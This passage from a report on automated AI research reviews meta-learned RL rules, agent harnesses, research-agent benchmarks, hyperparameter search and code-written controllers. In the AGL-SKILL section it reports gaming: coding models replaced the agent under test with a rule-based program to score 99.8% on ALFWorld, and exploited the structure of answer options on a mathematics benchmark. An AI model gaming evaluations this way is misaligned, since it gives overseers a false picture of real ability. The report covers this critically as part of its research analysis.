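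2. The meta-network reads a stretch of play, including the rewards, and produces targets, which are the outputs the agent should have given.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several adjustments, the system works out how each weight in the meta-network should change for the agents to earn more reward.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents learn nothing useful from its first targets. After discovery, its weights stay fixed and it can train new agents from scratch. This method calculates a direction of improvement for every weight in the rule, whereas an evolutionary search gets only one score from each test.

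Nobody had specified what the extra predictions should mean. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others how random the agent's later choices would be.

The team produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. It produced a second, Disco103, from 103 environments: those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 more challenging tasks.

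*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third party's notes on the *Nature* article, gives the main results. Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published human-designed rule. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on the usual Atari scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, which was not used to discover it. In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without any game-specific help.

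Disco103 was about as good on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks in the article's main comparison. It reached human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to the human-designed MuZero in the puzzle game Sokoban. Neither game was in its discovery set.

Oh and colleagues conclude that discovery improves with more experience and with more numerous, varied and complex environments. Comparing the two rules does not separate these causes, because Disco103 had nearly twice the computation of Disco57 as well as nearly twice the environments. Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 66,000 core-hours, while Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000.

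Gaspard's much smaller experiment is consistent with their conclusion. He trained a meta-network on 16 artificial games for about 225 million steps, less than 1% of the 34 billion Disco57 needed to reach its best form. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games he tried, but on all six human-designed games it did worse than DQN, a rule DeepMind researchers published in 2015. His agents were also much smaller than DiscoRL's, so the shortage of training experience may not be the only reason his rule did worse than DQN.

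Disco103 itself beat DQN on only two of those six games. It scored 874 against DQN's 409 in Qbert, but 1.6 against 9.2 in Breakout. The test used very small networks and far less training than the published evaluation, and the agents read the game console's memory instead of the screen. Gaspard's results therefore don't contradict the *Nature* results, but they show that the learned rule can lose to an old one designed by humans when conditions change.

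Another apparent advantage of Disco103 disappeared under closer testing. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reversed the controls in Catch, a simple game, after agents had learned to play it. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but DQN did slightly better once both had the same capacity for storing past play. On two tasks that run without a break, Disco103 did better on one and DQN on the other.

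### Human choices and the cost of a test

All four searches left important decisions to people:

| Search | What people still chose | Test of each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Types of layer, range of sizes, training procedure | 50 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations, three-part program, tasks | Less than a millisecond on average, on tiny tasks |
| Lion | AdamW as the starting point, 45 functions, larger tests for the final selection | Up to 20 minutes on one chip |
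| DiscoRL | The agent's network, the form of its updates, the games | Rewards earned by agents while learning |

Automated design did best when people gave it one component to improve and a test that resembled real use. DiscoRL searched only for an update rule, which it learned from full Atari games. AutoML-Zero, which assumed the least about machine learning, made the least progress beyond existing methods. This fits Sutton's observation that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. He would expect a search with fewer assumptions to do better eventually, but none of these experiments ran long enough to show that.

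Cheaper chips alone would not make a blind search like AutoML-Zero's work on realistic problems. One processor core testing 10,000 programs a second gets through 10^12 in about three years. One chip taking 20 minutes per program, as in the search for Lion, would need about 38 million years. Evolution needs far fewer tests than blind search, and starting from AdamW reduced the number further, which is why human knowledge was so valuable when each test took so much compute.

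Researchers have made tests much faster but less accurate. Li and Talwalkar estimated that fully training one text network takes half a GPU-day, while weight sharing cut this to about 12 seconds, a 3,600-fold saving. Short tests can rank designs in the wrong order. When they ran DARTS four times on images, the design with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest error of the four after 600.

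An AI research agent would face the same problem. It might propose better candidates than random changes, but it would still have to choose between a few realistic tests and many unreliable ones. Human choices also remain when language models propose the candidates. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lets candidates change only the reinforcement learning agent's learning rule and keeps its network and optimizer fixed.

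The search for Lion is also relevant to Javed's point that a new approach almost always makes results worse at first. The search allowed programs to contain instructions that had no effect, and by the end these made up about 70% of the total. Chen and colleagues explain that a single change can alter only one instruction, so a larger redesign needs harmless intermediate steps. Allowing such steps helps a new idea that makes no difference at first, but a program with a lower score is still unlikely to produce offspring.

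It is hard to say how much of DiscoRL's success came from its method and how much from its scale. Nobody has tested a much simpler method with the same environments and computation, the kind of comparison Li and Talwalkar made for architecture search. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning reinforcement learning algorithms.

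The evaluator also influenced whether a search produced something tailored or general. Zoph and Le scored their image networks only on CIFAR-10 and got a network tailored to that dataset. AutoML-Zero added different techniques for different tasks. DiscoRL was scored on dozens of games at once and found a rule that also worked on games not used in the search. Automated research could therefore produce either kind of system, and a laboratory that scores its agents on a single benchmark should expect a tailored one.

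## Experiments on how much human design an AI researcher needs

The automated searches in the previous section all followed procedures that people had written. AutoML-Zero could produce a new learning program, but it could not change its search procedure, for example by testing fewer programs more carefully. A language model can make such changes, so people building an AI research agent must choose how much of the research procedure to write for it. If the bitter lesson applies to the AI researcher, a human-written procedure should help weak models and then stop helping as models improve.

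### What a harness determines

A language model only produces text. The harness around it runs the commands in that text, returns the results, and controls what the model sees and when the work ends. Some harnesses also fix the order of the research steps.

SkillOpt is a heavily structured example. It improves a skill, which is a written guide that an AI agent uses for a particular kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

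1. The agent attempts a fixed batch of tasks with the current skill.
2. A language model examines the successes and the failures separately.
3. The model proposes changes, using only a few permitted types of edit.
4. The harness tests the new version and keeps it only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks.
5. The cycle repeats on a fixed schedule.

At the other extreme, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, sketches a harness in about 90 lines of Python. The model can run shell commands and read, write or edit files, and it decides what to try and in what order. The harness returns the result of each action and shortens the record when it gets too long.

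Recent comparisons on software engineering tasks have found little benefit from elaborate harnesses. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that on 100 tasks a bare harness was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two cost at least twice as much to run, largely because of their longer instructions and extra tools. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about the software that runs AI models for users, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 worked faster in their makers' harnesses than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, but they cost more and passed fewer tasks. Each of these figures comes from only three runs.

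In work like this, somebody has already decided what the software should do. A researcher also has to choose which ideas are worth testing, and a human-written procedure might help more with that choice.

### Greedy search against tree search

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning problems in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from little data. For each problem, the agent received a working method from a public research codebase and had to improve it. It could run 100 experiments, each up to 40 minutes on one GPU, and it made three separate attempts. All six agents used GPT-5.4 with the same code editor and testing system, so they differed mainly in how they chose the next experiment.

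The score is the improvement on held-out test data divided by the difference between the worst and best possible results. An agent that raises accuracy from 60% to 79%, for example, scores 0.19. The table also includes AdaptiveSearch, which the researchers built after seeing how the other six had done.

| Agent | How it chooses the next experiment | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy search, then several branches once progress stalls | 0.208 |
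| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy search | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates between improving the best version and repairing failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution with several populations | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A list of ideas, each pursued separately | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

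Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has the simplest strategy. It keeps a change only if the validation score improves. The AI Scientist v2 has the most complex strategy. It can branch off from any promising earlier version, while a language model keeps a journal of the results. The two programs' average scores were almost identical. AIRA, which uses the search method that transformed computer Go, tied for last place.

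The averages hide large differences between problems. On one representation-learning problem, Autoresearch scored 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113. On a privacy problem, Autoresearch led 0.575 to 0.482. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes improve the result but gets stuck when most changes fail. The second case fits Javed's remark about new approaches.

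AdaptiveSearch was an attempt to combine the two strategies. It starts exactly like Autoresearch, but if the score has not improved for a set number of experiments, it develops several of the best versions found so far in parallel. When the researchers divided the problems by how often changes had helped, Autoresearch came first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. AdaptiveSearch was in the top two in both groups.

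This suggests that some human-designed structure still helps, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 problems that had given them the idea for it, and its lead over The AI Scientist v2 is only 0.015. The AI Scientist v2's results on one continual-learning problem varied so much between attempts that luck on that problem alone could easily shift its overall average by 0.01.

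The experiment may also understate what elaborate agents can do, because Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and supporting tools to make the comparison fair. The main comparison used a single language model, so it cannot show whether structure becomes less useful as models improve.

Across the 324 runs, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent used had almost no correlation with its final score. But every agent had the same number of experiments, so this result concerns only the computation spent on thinking and writing code.

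### One model and a record of its attempts

In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the bitter lesson on systems that use language models to write heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that gives a good answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. A heuristic for it might choose the next city from those not yet visited.

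Earlier systems put the language model inside an evolutionary algorithm. EoH, for instance, keeps a population of heuristics, selects some of them, and has the model produce new candidates using four fixed kinds of operation. ReEvo also has the model reflect on the results.

SimpleEvol removes the population, the selection rule and the fixed operations. The model writes one heuristic at a time, along with a short description. The harness runs the heuristic and adds the score, the running time and any error messages to the record. Every few attempts, the model condenses the record into notes, and the best heuristic so far stays in its context.

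Zhu and colleagues allowed each system 820 heuristics per run and tested ten language models, running each combination three times. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini, the strongest reasoning model in the comparison. Each figure is the percentage by which the solutions were worse than reference solutions from a strong existing solver.

| Problem | FunSearch | EoH | ReEvo | SimpleEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
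| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 5.50 | 6.76 | 7.98 | 4.77 |
| Travelling salesman, 200 cities | 10.35 | 10.56 | 12.10 | 9.49 |
| Vehicle routing, 50 customers | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Vehicle routing, 200 customers | 4.46 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 4.26 |

SimpleEvol did best in every case, although its lead on the largest routing problem was tiny. On a standard set of factory-scheduling problems, it had the best result with eight of the ten models.

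To test whether simple systems benefit more from better models, the team scored each system on how much of it people had designed. The score is the sum of the number of components that direct the search, the number of different operations for the model, and the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of model calls. EoH has two components and four operations and made about 828 calls, so it scores 2 + 4 + 2.9 = 8.9. SimpleEvol scores 6.0, FunSearch 6.9 and ReEvo 9.1.

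The team then measured how steeply each system's performance rose with the model's ability, which they estimated from four general benchmarks. On the travelling salesman problem, the slopes were 2.2 for SimpleEvol, 1.8 for FunSearch, 1.5 for EoH and 0.8 for ReEvo. The order was the same for vehicle routing, and on both problems the systems with less human design had steeper slopes.

However, performance in this calculation is essentially 1 divided by the gap to the reference solution, which favours whichever system is already ahead. Suppose one system's gap is 8% with a weak model and 4% with a strong one, while another's is 4% and 2%. The first system's performance rises from 12.5 to 25, and the second's from 25 to 50. The second slope is twice as steep, even though both systems halved their gaps. The rankings for individual models are better evidence. SimpleEvol was competitive when using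 the weaker models and ranked first more often when using the stronger ones, especially in vehicle routing.

SimpleEvol still needs some of its structure. In tests with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, hiding the best heuristic from the model raised the gap on 50-customer routing problems from 3.1% to 11.5%, and removing the notes raised it to 7.4%. People had also written the solver around each heuristic, so the model designed only one part of a larger method.

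### Letting the model choose the procedure

Xue and Yang tested the effect of model ability more directly. They compared Open-Ended Optimization with SkillOpt and with GEPA, which evolves a pool of skills on a fixed plan. All three start from the same skill, data and goal. In Open-Ended Optimization, the model that improves the skill decides which examples to inspect, what to rewrite, when to run a test and when to stop.

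When GPT-5.5 improved the skills, the open-ended setup won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 percentage points. The skills were for answering questions from web snippets or office documents, editing spreadsheets and solving multiple-choice mathematics problems. The open-ended setup used a median of about a third of SkillOpt's token budget for testing skills. It saved much less on the improving model's own tokens, and in three of the eight settings it slightly exceeded SkillOpt's budget for them.

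The result changed when a weaker model did the improving. The table shows the percentage of test questions that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered correctly with the finished skill.

| Model improving the skill | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, SkillOpt | Web questions, open-ended | Web questions, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | failed | 55.6 | failed | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
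| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The smallest model could not produce a valid command in the open-ended setup, so it never ran a test. SkillOpt let the model continue by supplying the sequence of steps. On the web questions, though, the finished skill scored slightly below the original skill's 66.9%.

Switching from the middle model to GPT-5.5 added 16.1 and 7.1 points in the open-ended setup, but only 2.4 and 0.6 points with SkillOpt. The hand-built procedure helps at first, then its gains level off and a less structured approach overtakes it, which closely matches Sutton's second and third observations. However, Sutton was writing about growth in computation, while here the model's ability grows.

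The evidence for the reversal comes from two tasks, with a single run per score, and GPT-5.5's lead in mathematics is five questions out of 124. But other work is consistent with the reversal. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Harness-Bench, in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness, and another analysis in which the choice of model mattered more than that of harness.

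These tasks resemble only a small part of research. The model has to guess why an agent fails, change something and test it, as a researcher would. But it edits a page of instructions, each test is quick, and the answers are known. People also set the goal, the budget and the test in every setup. Xue and Yang recommend keeping those decisions outside the model's control, so their result supports giving a strong model freedom only over its method.

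### Advice for current models

Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave newer models more freedom in *AGL-SKILL*. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working in standard coding harnesses, had $5, $10 or $25 to improve an agent based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. They could edit the agent's instructions, tools and code. In some runs, the model received only a description of the task. In others, it also received a guide to this kind of optimization, which explained how to track the budget, which changes were possible and how to learn from failures.

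The guide made no clear difference. The improved agents got 74.1% of the test tasks right when the model worked without the guide and 72.7% when it worked with it, averaged over five benchmarks. Telling the model to work in two phases, use subagents or develop several versions side by side did not help consistently either. Tsui and colleagues attribute most of the differences to chance variation between runs. The guided models found much the same solutions as the unguided ones, but slightly less often.

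The unguided models also beat SkillOpt by about 15 points on average. That comparison is less fair, because SkillOpt can change only a written guide and because Tsui and colleagues used its developers' scores instead of rerunning it.

The models found shortcuts on two of the benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the coding model replaced the agent's language model with a fixed, rule-based program in almost every run, and the unguided runs averaged 99.8%. On the mathematics benchmark, most of the finished agents answered some questions from the structure of the answer options alone. On the other three benchmarks, the unguided models beat SkillOpt by an average of about 10 points.

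The ALFWorld result is a small version of the scenario Patel described. Without human advice, a general AI researcher chose to write a tailored system full of rules because such a system scored well. The program costs almost nothing to run and works on new games of the same kind. But as Tsui and colleagues point out, it does not improve the agent's general ability.

More money helped only slightly. The 25-dollar runs beat the 5-dollar runs in two thirds of the comparisons, and by only 3 points on average. A quarter of the 25-dollar runs stopped with more than a fifth of the money unspent. Strong models gained little from extra computation or advice on tasks this small, so the experiment is a poor test of which would matter more on a hard research problem.

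Tsui and colleagues also describe VeRO, a harness for coding agents that improve other agents. VeRO records every version, limits the number of tests and keeps detailed logs. Giving Claude Code VeRO's testing tools and library of useful patterns changed the average score by only 0.02. A different agent built on the same library produced a larger gain, so how an agent uses the patterns may matter as much as whether it has them.

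### Structure that still helps

Results from Arbor, a recent system from Microsoft Research and Renmin University of China, however, suggest that human design helps. Arbor has a coordinator that sets the research direction and separate agents that run the experiments. It stores every hypothesis and result in a tree, including the failures, so later experiments can build on them. Techzine's *Arbor enables AI agents to learn from their own mistakes* reports that Arbor improved results more than 2.5 times as much as Claude Code and Codex did with the same budget. On a search task, Arbor raised accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%, while the other two reached 53.3% and 50%.

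The models in these tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so weak models cannot explain the result. The length of the work may explain part of it. The coding agents in AGL-SKILL typically tested their changes only a handful of times, so they had little to remember. Arbor, by contrast, is for long projects, in which an agent without good records can repeat its mistakes.

The type of structure may matter too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from the parts that organise the work, such as separate roles or limits on how much each agent has to read. According to the paper, better models will probably make the instructions unnecessary, but there is no clear reason why they would make the organisation unnecessary too. A task too long for the model to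 read at once will always need some harness.

That distinction fits most of the evidence. SimpleEvol did well without fixed operations but poorly without its notes. Current models did no better with a guide to optimization, while Arbor gained from a shared record and a division of labour. The AGL-SKILL runs are an exception, since dividing the work among subagents did not help. Records and separate roles contain little knowledge of any particular task, which makes them closer to Sutton's general methods than to the rules he warned against.

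Harnesses written by AI can also save computation. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an AI agent adapts the harness of a small language model to routine business tasks. On many of these tasks, the small model then does as well as a large one at 90% lower cost. This works because most of the difficulty in such a task is the same every time, so the agent can solve it once and put the solution into instructions and tools. Research problems vary more, so a tailored harness would probably save less on them.

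It is unclear how well such improvements carry over to other models. Tsui and colleagues improved agents based on only one model and left testing them in a different harness to future work.

### Whether the knowledge has moved into the model

A minimal harness may contain little human knowledge only because the model already has it. GPT-5.5's training data probably included many descriptions of how to run experiments and improve prompts, and companies also train models on tasks that people designed. If so, a short harness is enough for the model, just as an experienced researcher needs fewer instructions than a student.

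One of Xue and Yang's experiments separates part of this effect by having GPT-5.5 rewrite a skill once, without seeing any examples or running any tests. On the web questions, this rewrite gained 2.1 points with the small model, compared with 8.2 for the open-ended setup, and 5.0 points with GPT-5.5 itself, compared with 8.6. In mathematics, the untested rewrite made both models worse, while the open-ended setup improved them by 30 points or more. So most of the gains depended on feedback from tests. But GPT-5.5 may have learned to use feedback well partly from people, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

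An agent's training and its harness also depend on each other. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a study in which agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed, while training designed with the harness in mind improved agents on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. An agent that seems to need no human structure may therefore depend on conditions like those in its training. A better test would give one model the same open and prescribed procedures before and after it was trained to work as an agent.

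Sutton could accept much of this objection, because further training can change what a model has learned. But the objection does mean that these comparisons are evidence only against writing the research procedure into the harness. They don't show how much human knowledge an AI researcher needs in total, which is the question Rogers raised about training data.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticized relying on neural networks alone, considers Claude Code partly hand-written symbolic AI. If he is right, one of the most successful AI products succeeded partly because of the approach rejected in the bitter lesson.

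Every harness contains ordinary program code, even the 90-line one, so the presence of such code is weak evidence of how much it contributes. Comparisons with simpler harnesses are better evidence, and they suggest that most of Claude Code's extra structure adds little accuracy on software tasks. That structure may still be worth having for speed, as in SWE-Serve, or for safety and ease of use, which the comparisons do not measure.

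Marcus could find better support in the ALFWorld runs, where a program of explicit rules did far better than the language model it replaced, although a language model wrote the rules.

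## Experiments on what AI researchers build

Patel conjectured that with millions of AI researchers, writing knowledge into systems task by task might become worthwhile again. In several experiments from 2026, AI agents worked on harder problems than the household tasks in the previous section, and their developers compared the results with methods that people had designed or that networks had learned from data. The comparisons show what kinds of improvements agents tend to find and, in some cases, whether those improvements still work on larger models or new tasks.

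### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, which the previous section compared with more elaborate agents, starts from a working program that trains a small language model. The agent may change anything in that program, but not the separate code that prepares the data and measures the result. Each experiment has four steps:

1. The agent reads the program and the record of earlier experiments, then makes a change, for example to the learning rate or the number of layers.
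2. The program trains a model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The harness measures how well the model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte. A lower figure is better.
4. If the figure has fallen, the change stays. If not, the agent goes back to the previous version.

Garry's List points out that the fixed time limit and the single measure make very different changes comparable. A bigger network, for instance, may learn more from each step but complete fewer steps in five minutes. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour.

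VentureBeat reports that the agent lowered the loss by about 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, in one overnight run of 126 experiments. Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and roughly 20 helped. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) describes the larger model as "still fairly small".

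Karpathy had already spent months tuning this kind of training program by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found fine adjustments that he had overlooked. Some of them interacted, and a person can easily miss interactions that a systematic search would easily find.

These changes don't clearly belong on either side of Patel's question. A better learning rate is tuning for a particular training program. It contains no knowledge about language, so it isn't the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against, and it isn't a new way of learning either. Its value depends on whether the same settings suit the next program.

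By the timing argument earlier in this report, an 11% saving is equivalent to about 26 days of growth in computation if it grows fivefold a year, and about three months if it doubles every 18 months. The agent needed two days, so the work was quick enough to be useful even if the settings soon go out of date. But the saving is only 13 minutes per training run. If the search and the training used the same hardware, the laboratory would have to train about 220 such models to recover the two days. The search makes more sense if the changes also help with much larger runs, but one test on a fairly small model provides little evidence of whether they do.

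The 11% is also the combined effect of all 20 changes. With 700 attempts, some changes will look better by luck. If a useless change had a one in fifty chance of lowering the loss slightly, the agent would keep about 14 useless changes. The test on the larger model shows that some of the 20 changes are real improvements, but not that all of them are.

### Agents against older tuning methods

Long before language models could tune training programs, other software could search over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that research agents offer little that these older tools don't if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design.

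*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with classical algorithms on autoresearch itself. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute experiments. The classical algorithms could change 14 settings, which the team extracted automatically from the training program, within ranges that people had set. One kind of agent could change the same 14 settings, while another could rewrite the whole program, as in Karpathy's version.

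Two of the older methods, TPE and CMA-ES, did particularly well. TPE estimates where good and bad settings lie, then tries new ones where good settings are common relative to bad ones. CMA-ES samples settings from a distribution centred on its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour those that scored well.

| Method | What it could change | Best loss, average of three runs |
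|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole program | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole program | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

When the agent could adjust only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. The team thinks the smaller language models struggled to keep track of what earlier trials had shown. Two other methods based on language models were given the full record of trials, but they still ran out of memory about as often as random search, which did so in 56% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE.

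Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the strongest agent falls short of the best older method. But Opus 4.6 and TPE differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs, so a tie is the fairer reading. However, the 24-hour budget covers only the training experiments and excludes the computation the language model used to read and write code. TPE needs almost no computation beyond the experiments.

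The tie is still informative because the agent had much more freedom. It could have invented a new kind of layer or a new optimizer, but it did no better than a method that can only adjust 14 settings. Either the agent could not find better designs, or five minutes of training leaves little to gain from anything except tuning.

Centaur, the team's own method, had the best result. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials a language model is given the current state of CMA-ES and may replace its proposal. In one trial, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware, and switched the network to shorter attention windows, which save memory. CMA-ES starts without this knowledge, so the language model contributed what it had learned from people, and the search tested it. But when Qwen3.5-27B was used on 80% of the trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

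The experiment covers one small training task. The agents also had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, which later systems often have.

### An agent that writes rules for spending computation

Agents can also work on methods for using computation, which Sutton thinks researchers should look for. A language model often answers better if it writes several solutions to a problem and gives the most common answer. Developers have written many rules for how many solutions to start, how long to continue each one and when to stop. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write such a rule.

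Their system, AutoTTS, avoids running the language model during the search. The team first had four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, write 128 solutions to each problem in AIME24, a mathematics competition. It cut the solutions into pieces of 500 tokens and recorded the answer the model would have given after each piece. A candidate rule works through these recordings. At each point it can start another solution, continue or abandon an existing one, check a solution's current answer, or give a final answer. The score increases for correct answers and decreases with the amount of computation used.

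Claude Code wrote and revised the rule over five rounds. The search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes, which doesn't seem to include making the recordings. At the lengths the paper reports, recording 128 solutions from each of four models to each of AIME24's 30 problems would take roughly 230 million tokens.

Zheng and colleagues report that the rule used 69.5% fewer tokens than a fixed vote among 64 solutions, with the same average accuracy. They measured this on two competitions that the agent had not used in its search. The table also includes ASC, a rule that people wrote in 2023. It draws one solution at a time and stops once enough answers agree. Each entry gives accuracy and the number of tokens per problem.

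| Model | Vote among 64 | ASC | AutoTTS, economical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2%, 914,000 | 23.2%, 617,000 | 21.8%, 254,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3%, 1,094,000 | 34.3%, 594,000 | 38.6%, 344,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1%, 1,128,000 | 60.2%, 333,000 | 59.8%, 349,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8%, 1,196,000 | 62.8%, 486,000 | 61.1%, 379,000 |

The fixed vote is a weak baseline. When the agent's rule is compared with ASC instead, its average saving falls to about 35%, and on the 4-billion-parameter model ASC was slightly better in both accuracy and saving. The equal average accuracy also depends on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the agent's rule gained more than four points. On the other three models it lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points. The agent's rule does have one advantage over ASC, which has to wait for each solution before it starts the next and so makes poor use of chips that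 could work on many at once.

The agent's rule tracks how agreement among the solutions changes over time, instead of stopping as soon as a majority passes some level. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the rule starts more solutions when confidence stalls and abandons one only after it has disagreed with the majority several times. The rule also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions outside mathematics, where it scored 41.6% using 151,000 tokens, compared with 41.0% using 186,000 for ASC. Nothing in the rule refers to mathematics, so the agent had produced a fairly general method, though people had already found more or less the same one.

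People still did much of the design. They chose the possible actions, the score and the recordings. They also required every rule to have a single setting for how much computation to spend, which determined all its other thresholds. Without this requirement, the agent wrote rules with up to ten free settings, and the final rule used 84% fewer tokens but lost about four points of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to the problems used in the search, but accuracy fell about as much on those problems (4.5 points) as on new ones, so the agent seems simply to have cut computation too far. The team also found that the agent needed detailed logs of each rule's decisions. When it had only the final scores, it produced a rule that was less accurate and used 43% more tokens.

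### Game programs without neural networks

In the cases closest to what Patel had in mind, an agent writes explicit rules for a task that developers normally give to a trained network. *Learning Beyond Gradients*, an essay that Jiayi Weng published in May 2026, describes programs of this kind that play video games and control simulated robots. Weng maintains software for running game environments and wanted players that needed little compute to test it. He asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write them without training any network.

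In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the first good version scored 387. It returned every ball but got caught in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex studied the recording and added a rule that shifts the paddle slightly whenever the score stops rising, which raised the score to 507. Further corrections for fast balls and for the last few bricks raised it to 864, the maximum. The finished program calculates where the ball will land and works only for Breakout.

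Weng then ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games, with two kinds of input and three attempts each, for a total of 342 runs without human help. He compared the programs with two versions of PPO, a standard learning method designed by people. After one million steps of play, the programs were far ahead. After about 9.7 million, the programs that saw the screen had a median score of 0.81 on the Atari scale used for DiscoRL, where a human player scores 1. The PPO networks had medians of 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps.

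The comparison counts only steps in the game. It leaves out the computation GPT-5.4 used to read logs and write code, and the computation used to train the PPO networks, so it doesn't show which approach used less computation. Ten million steps is also a small amount of experience for a method that learns from it. Networks trained with DiscoRL's Disco57 rule scored far higher. Their scores are averaged differently, but the gap suggests that trained networks can score much higher with more experience.

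Weng doesn't report how any program did on a game it wasn't written for, and most could hardly work on one. In an extreme case, the best program from the run on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult exploration game, scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves, so it would probably fail if anything in the game changed.

The work on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, is more interesting for Sutton's argument. Codex began with a rhythmic gait that scored 2,291, then adjusted its rhythm and balance to reach 3,162. After that, broader tuning no longer helped reliably. Codex added a planner that tries out dozens of small variations in a simulator before each step, and the score eventually reached 6,146, though some of the later gains came from further changes to the gait. The hand-written rules had levelled off and search produced the breakthrough, much as Sutton's third and fourth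 observations predict. The difference is that an AI wrote the rules and noticed the plateau within about 50,000 steps of simulated walking.

Weng argues that the rules in past rule-based systems were often strong enough, but the systems failed because maintaining them took more work than people could manage. A rule that fixed one case broke another, and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents can rerun old tests after every change and rewrite the program when it becomes a mess. This is a concrete version of Patel's argument that emphasizes the work of maintaining rules instead of writing them. But Weng thinks rules can pile up until even an agent can't maintain them, and he can't imagine pure program code recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. He suggests that small networks should handle perception and that agents should write the rest.

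### Robot programs on changed tasks

In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) built similar robot controllers and, unlike Weng, tested them on altered tasks. RHO has a coding agent write a folder of program files to control a robot arm. The agent can run the robot in simulation, read error messages and edit several files before it submits a version. The finished program runs without a language model writing or correcting code, but it calls trained networks to find objects in the camera image and plan grasps.

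The team developed one program on LIBERO, a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, then tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the instructions. The competing systems, π0.5 and OpenVLA, are networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. They were trained on demonstrations of the original tasks, while RHO learned from rewards in the simulator without demonstrations.

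| System | Success on the changed tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 12.83% |
| CaP-Agent0, a language model that writes code during the task | 18.17% |
| RHO | 45.0% |

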